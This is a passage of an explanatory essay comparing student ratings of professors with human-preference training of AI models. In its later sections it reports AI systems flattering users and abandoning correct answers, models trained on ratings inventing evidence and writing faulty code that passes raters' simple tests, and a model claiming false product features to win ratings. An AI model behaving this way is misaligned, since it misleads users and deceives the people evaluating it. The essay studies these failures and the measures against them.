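A second study found a similar pattern at Bocconi University in Milan, which trains students for ordinary careers in business, economics and law. Braga, Paccagnella and Pellizzari (2011), in *Evaluating students' evaluations of professors*, followed students who enrolled in 1998. The university had randomly assigned them to a class in each compulsory course, and within each degree program, all classes in a course took the same exam. Braga and colleagues measured teaching effectiveness in 230 classes by the grades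 the students later earned in other courses.

Teaching that was one standard deviation more effective lowered the rating of overall teaching quality by about half a standard deviation, enough to move a professor from the middle of the ratings to the 31st percentile. When the researchers instead measured teaching by grades in the same course, a one-standard-deviation improvement raised the rating by 0.24. Students filled in the forms before the exam, so they weren't rewarding a grade they had already received. The version Braga and colleagues published in 2014 also reports a negative correlation between effectiveness and ratings.

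They explain the result with a model in which students like good grades but dislike effort. A student's satisfaction is

U = x − e² / (2η)

where x is the grade, e is effort and η is ability. Effort costs an able student less. Suppose one professor drills the class on exam questions, so everyone gets a grade of 1 without any effort. Another teaches the subject properly, and each student's grade equals the effort he or she puts in. A student in the second class does best by choosing e = η, which gives a satisfaction of η/2.

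A student with an ability of 1.5 would therefore earn a grade of 1.5 from the demanding professor, but her satisfaction would be only 0.75, compared with 1 in the other class. She would learn more from the demanding professor but give that professor a lower rating. Only students with an ability above 2 prefer the demanding professor. The data fit this prediction, since ratings agreed better with effectiveness in classes with more high-ability students.

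Ratings also fell on cold and rainy days, although students were supposed to judge the whole course. Braga and colleagues take this as evidence that students report how satisfied they feel as well as what they think of the teaching.

### Ratings and the final exam

Most research on ratings uses a simpler design. Several professors teach sections of the same course, all the students take the same exam, and researchers check whether the sections with higher-rated professors do better. In 1981 Peter Cohen combined such studies and found a correlation of 0.43 between ratings and exam scores, which supporters of ratings have cited for decades.

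Uttl, White and Gonzalez (2017), in *Meta-analysis of faculty's teaching effectiveness*, collected 97 of these studies and found an average correlation of 0.23. Many of the studies had ten or fewer sections, and the smallest tended to report the highest correlations, which suggests publication bias. With seven sections, a correlation must exceed about 0.75 to be statistically significant. The largest study, with 190 sections, found a correlation of 0.04.

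After correcting for this problem, Uttl and colleagues estimated the correlation at 0.08 to 0.12. In the 34 studies that accounted for students' prior knowledge or ability, the corrected estimates ranged from −0.06 to 0.08. Ratings would explain 18% of the variation in exam results if the correlation were 0.43, and 1% if it were 0.1.

Uttl and colleagues conclude that students don't learn more from highly rated professors. Their estimates don't rule out a weak relationship, and the Air Force Academy and Bocconi studies found that students of higher-rated professors got better results in the same course. But none of this research justifies a university in treating a high rating as proof that students learned a lot.

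### Feeling that one has learned

Students may also misjudge their own learning. Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues (2019) compared lectures with active classes, where students work on problems themselves, in physics courses at Harvard. As the Harvard Gazette (2019) describes, the experiment took place in week 12 of the course. One group had a lecture while the other had an active class, and then the groups swapped. The students took a 12-question test and rated how much they felt they had learned. They learned more in the active classes but felt they had learned less. The researchers repeated the experiment the following semester, according to TheScienceBreaker's *Are students learning as much as they think they are?*

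Deslauriers and colleagues think students took the extra mental effort as a sign of poor learning. A smooth lecture can also make a subject seem easier than it is, and beginners know too little to notice what they have missed. The Teaching Professor, a publication for college teachers, reports that students with more prior expertise judged their learning more accurately. A statistics blog post, *Students learn more from active classrooms* (2023), accepts that the students learned more but doubts this explanation. Students may find it annoying to work in class when they could sit and listen.

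The result doesn't hold everywhere. In a randomized trial with medical students, *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School*, participants felt they learned more in the active sessions. The researchers suggest that advanced students may be better judges of their own learning. The result of a survey of existing courses, *Instructor facilitation mediates students' negative perceptions of active learning instruction*, was closer to the Harvard result. In classes with a lot of group activity, 67.5% of students felt they had learned a great deal, compared with 77% in classes with little.

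### The case for student ratings

Supporters of student ratings point out that students see far more of a professor's teaching than any colleague or administrator. Benton and Ryalls (2016), in *Challenging Misconceptions About Student Ratings of Instruction*, argue that this firsthand experience makes students' views useful as one source among several. Linse (2017) argues that research refutes many common complaints about ratings, and that universities often misuse them. Ryalls (2016), in *From Futile Reviews to Meaningful Student Feedback*, says ratings should make up no more than 30% to 50% of a teaching evaluation.

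In *Judging the Credibility of Quantitative Student Ratings of Instruction Research*, Benton and Li (2019) criticize Carrell and West for asserting without evidence that professors can get better ratings by inflating grades. That is a fair complaint about Carrell and West's introduction, but it doesn't affect their correlations, because calculus professors at the academy couldn't inflate grades. Benton and Li also describe a course in which students rated their own progress. Ratings of progress on the course's main objectives correlated with results on four of five exams, while ratings on unimportant objectives didn't. This shows that students know something about what they have learned, but it doesn't show whether the learning lasted. Benton, Li and Ryalls all worked for the IDEA Center, which provides rating forms to universities.

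The supporters' best evidence may come from Harvard itself. Deslauriers told the Harvard Gazette that overall course evaluations went up in every course his team had converted to active learning. Students who dislike a demanding class in the moment may appreciate it by the end of term, once they have seen the results. If so, the timing of a rating matters, as well as who gives it.

### How a preference becomes a habit

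Sycophancy is a model's tendency to say what the user wants to hear even when it is less accurate. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found it in five AI assistants. The assistants praised an argument more if the user claimed to like it, and often gave up a correct answer when the user questioned it.

The researchers then looked for the source in the human comparisons used to train reward models. Across about 15,000 comparisons, agreement with the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors of which answer the rater chose. Raters also valued accuracy, but they sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one, and a reward model trained on such comparisons sometimes scored the sycophantic answer higher too.

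Training can turn a slight preference into a strong habit. Suppose a model is equally likely to agree with a user or to correct him, and raters choose the agreeable answer 55% of the time. In the usual formula, this corresponds to a reward gap of 0.2. If training maximizes the reward minus a penalty β for moving away from the original policy π₀, the best possible policy is

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · e^(r/β)

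With β = 1, the trained model agrees 55% of the time, just as the raters would. With β = 0.1, the odds of agreeing rise by a factor of e², or about 7.4, and the model agrees 88% of the time, even though nobody in this example wanted a model that agrees that often.

Sharma and colleagues found that optimizing for a reward model's scores increased some kinds of sycophancy and reduced others. The assistant they tracked was already somewhat sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so ratings are not the only cause.

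Raters can also reward answers that are merely convincing. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, gave people 3 to 10 minutes to check a model's answers to reading questions and programming problems. Training on human preferences made the answers more persuasive but no more accurate. The rate at which people mistook wrong answers for right ones rose by 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 on the programming problems. The trained model had learned, for example, to invent evidence for wrong answers and to write faulty programs that passed the simple tests people tried.

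### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made the model flatter users and endorse bad ideas. The company began to withdraw the update within days. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new reward probably weakened the influence of the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check.

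Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran its standard evaluations, which looked good, and let a small group of users try the new version, which they seemed to like. Some expert testers felt something was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. Asking users whether they like a model can't reveal sycophancy, because users may like sycophantic answers.

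*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) measured how sycophancy affects users. Eleven models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. In experiments with 1,604 participants, those who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to reconcile. They also rated its answers as better and were more willing to use it again. As in the Harvard experiment, people preferred the version that served them worse, although here the harm was to their relationships rather than their learning.

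Developers can reduce sycophancy by targeting it directly. For GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI scored answers for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward. It reported that the share of sycophantic replies to prompts designed to provoke them fell from 14.5% to less than 6%. Developers have since released several newer generations of models, so these figures don't describe today's assistants.

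### How far the parallel holds

In both cases, ratings are misleading mainly because raters can easily tell whether an experience was pleasant but would need time or expertise to tell whether it was useful. Prior expertise seems to help students judge, and Wen and colleagues' raters had only a few minutes to find a mistake.

Ratings probably affect a model more than they affect a professor. A professor may ignore them or care more about the subject than about a promotion, while every preference the reward model has learned can change the weights of the model being trained. A model can also agree with each user separately, even if two users hold opposite views, whereas a professor gives one lecture to the whole class and can't agree with everybody in it.

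Some faults of student ratings matter less in AI training. A rater in a bad mood may score every answer lower, but if she compares two answers side by side, her mood affects both and mostly cancels out. Many raters are also paid to judge answers to other people's questions, so flattery sways them less than it sways a user who asks about his own poem.

We can't use the Air Force Academy and Bocconi results to predict how much a model's ratings will diverge from its usefulness, or to conclude that the two will be negatively correlated. People can often judge whether an answer is clear or follows their instructions, so ratings are a reasonable reward for those qualities.

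### Rewards for later outcomes

Carrell and West found the problem by looking at what happened to students afterwards. Developers could do the same with their users, and they can randomize more easily than a university. To detect a difference of 0.05 standard deviations between two versions of a model, they would need about 6,300 users per version, which is a small number for a popular chatbot.

Training on later outcomes is harder than testing with them. To train on them, developers have to determine which answers helped, and a user's exam result or health depends on much more than one conversation. If a single answer shifts the outcome by 0.05 standard deviations, about 400 users would have to receive it before its effect was even as large as the standard error. Developers would also have to wait weeks or months for each result.

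In one task in *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a model advises a customer on what to buy. If the customer rates the advice immediately, the model can earn a high rating by claiming that a product has a feature it lacks. Liang and colleagues therefore simulated what would happen after the purchase and showed this to the evaluator before asking for a rating. Models trained on these delayed ratings served users' actual goals better than models trained on immediate ones, including in a study with human participants. The tasks were simple consultations about products, restaurants and courses. Simulations of what follows from advice about a marriage or a career would be much less reliable.

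When a program can check the result, developers already reward outcomes instead of impressions. A coding model whose reward depends on unit tests gains nothing by sounding confident. Most advice can't be checked this way, and the later outcomes that companies can measure most easily are poor substitutes. For example, a developer could reward a model whenever the user came back the next day, but Cheng and colleagues' participants were more willing to return to the model that flattered them. Uesato and colleagues also warn about rewarding users' long-term satisfaction, since a model might raise it by changing what users want. The education research supports measuring later outcomes only if they show whether the person is better off, as grades in advanced engineering courses did for the calculus students.
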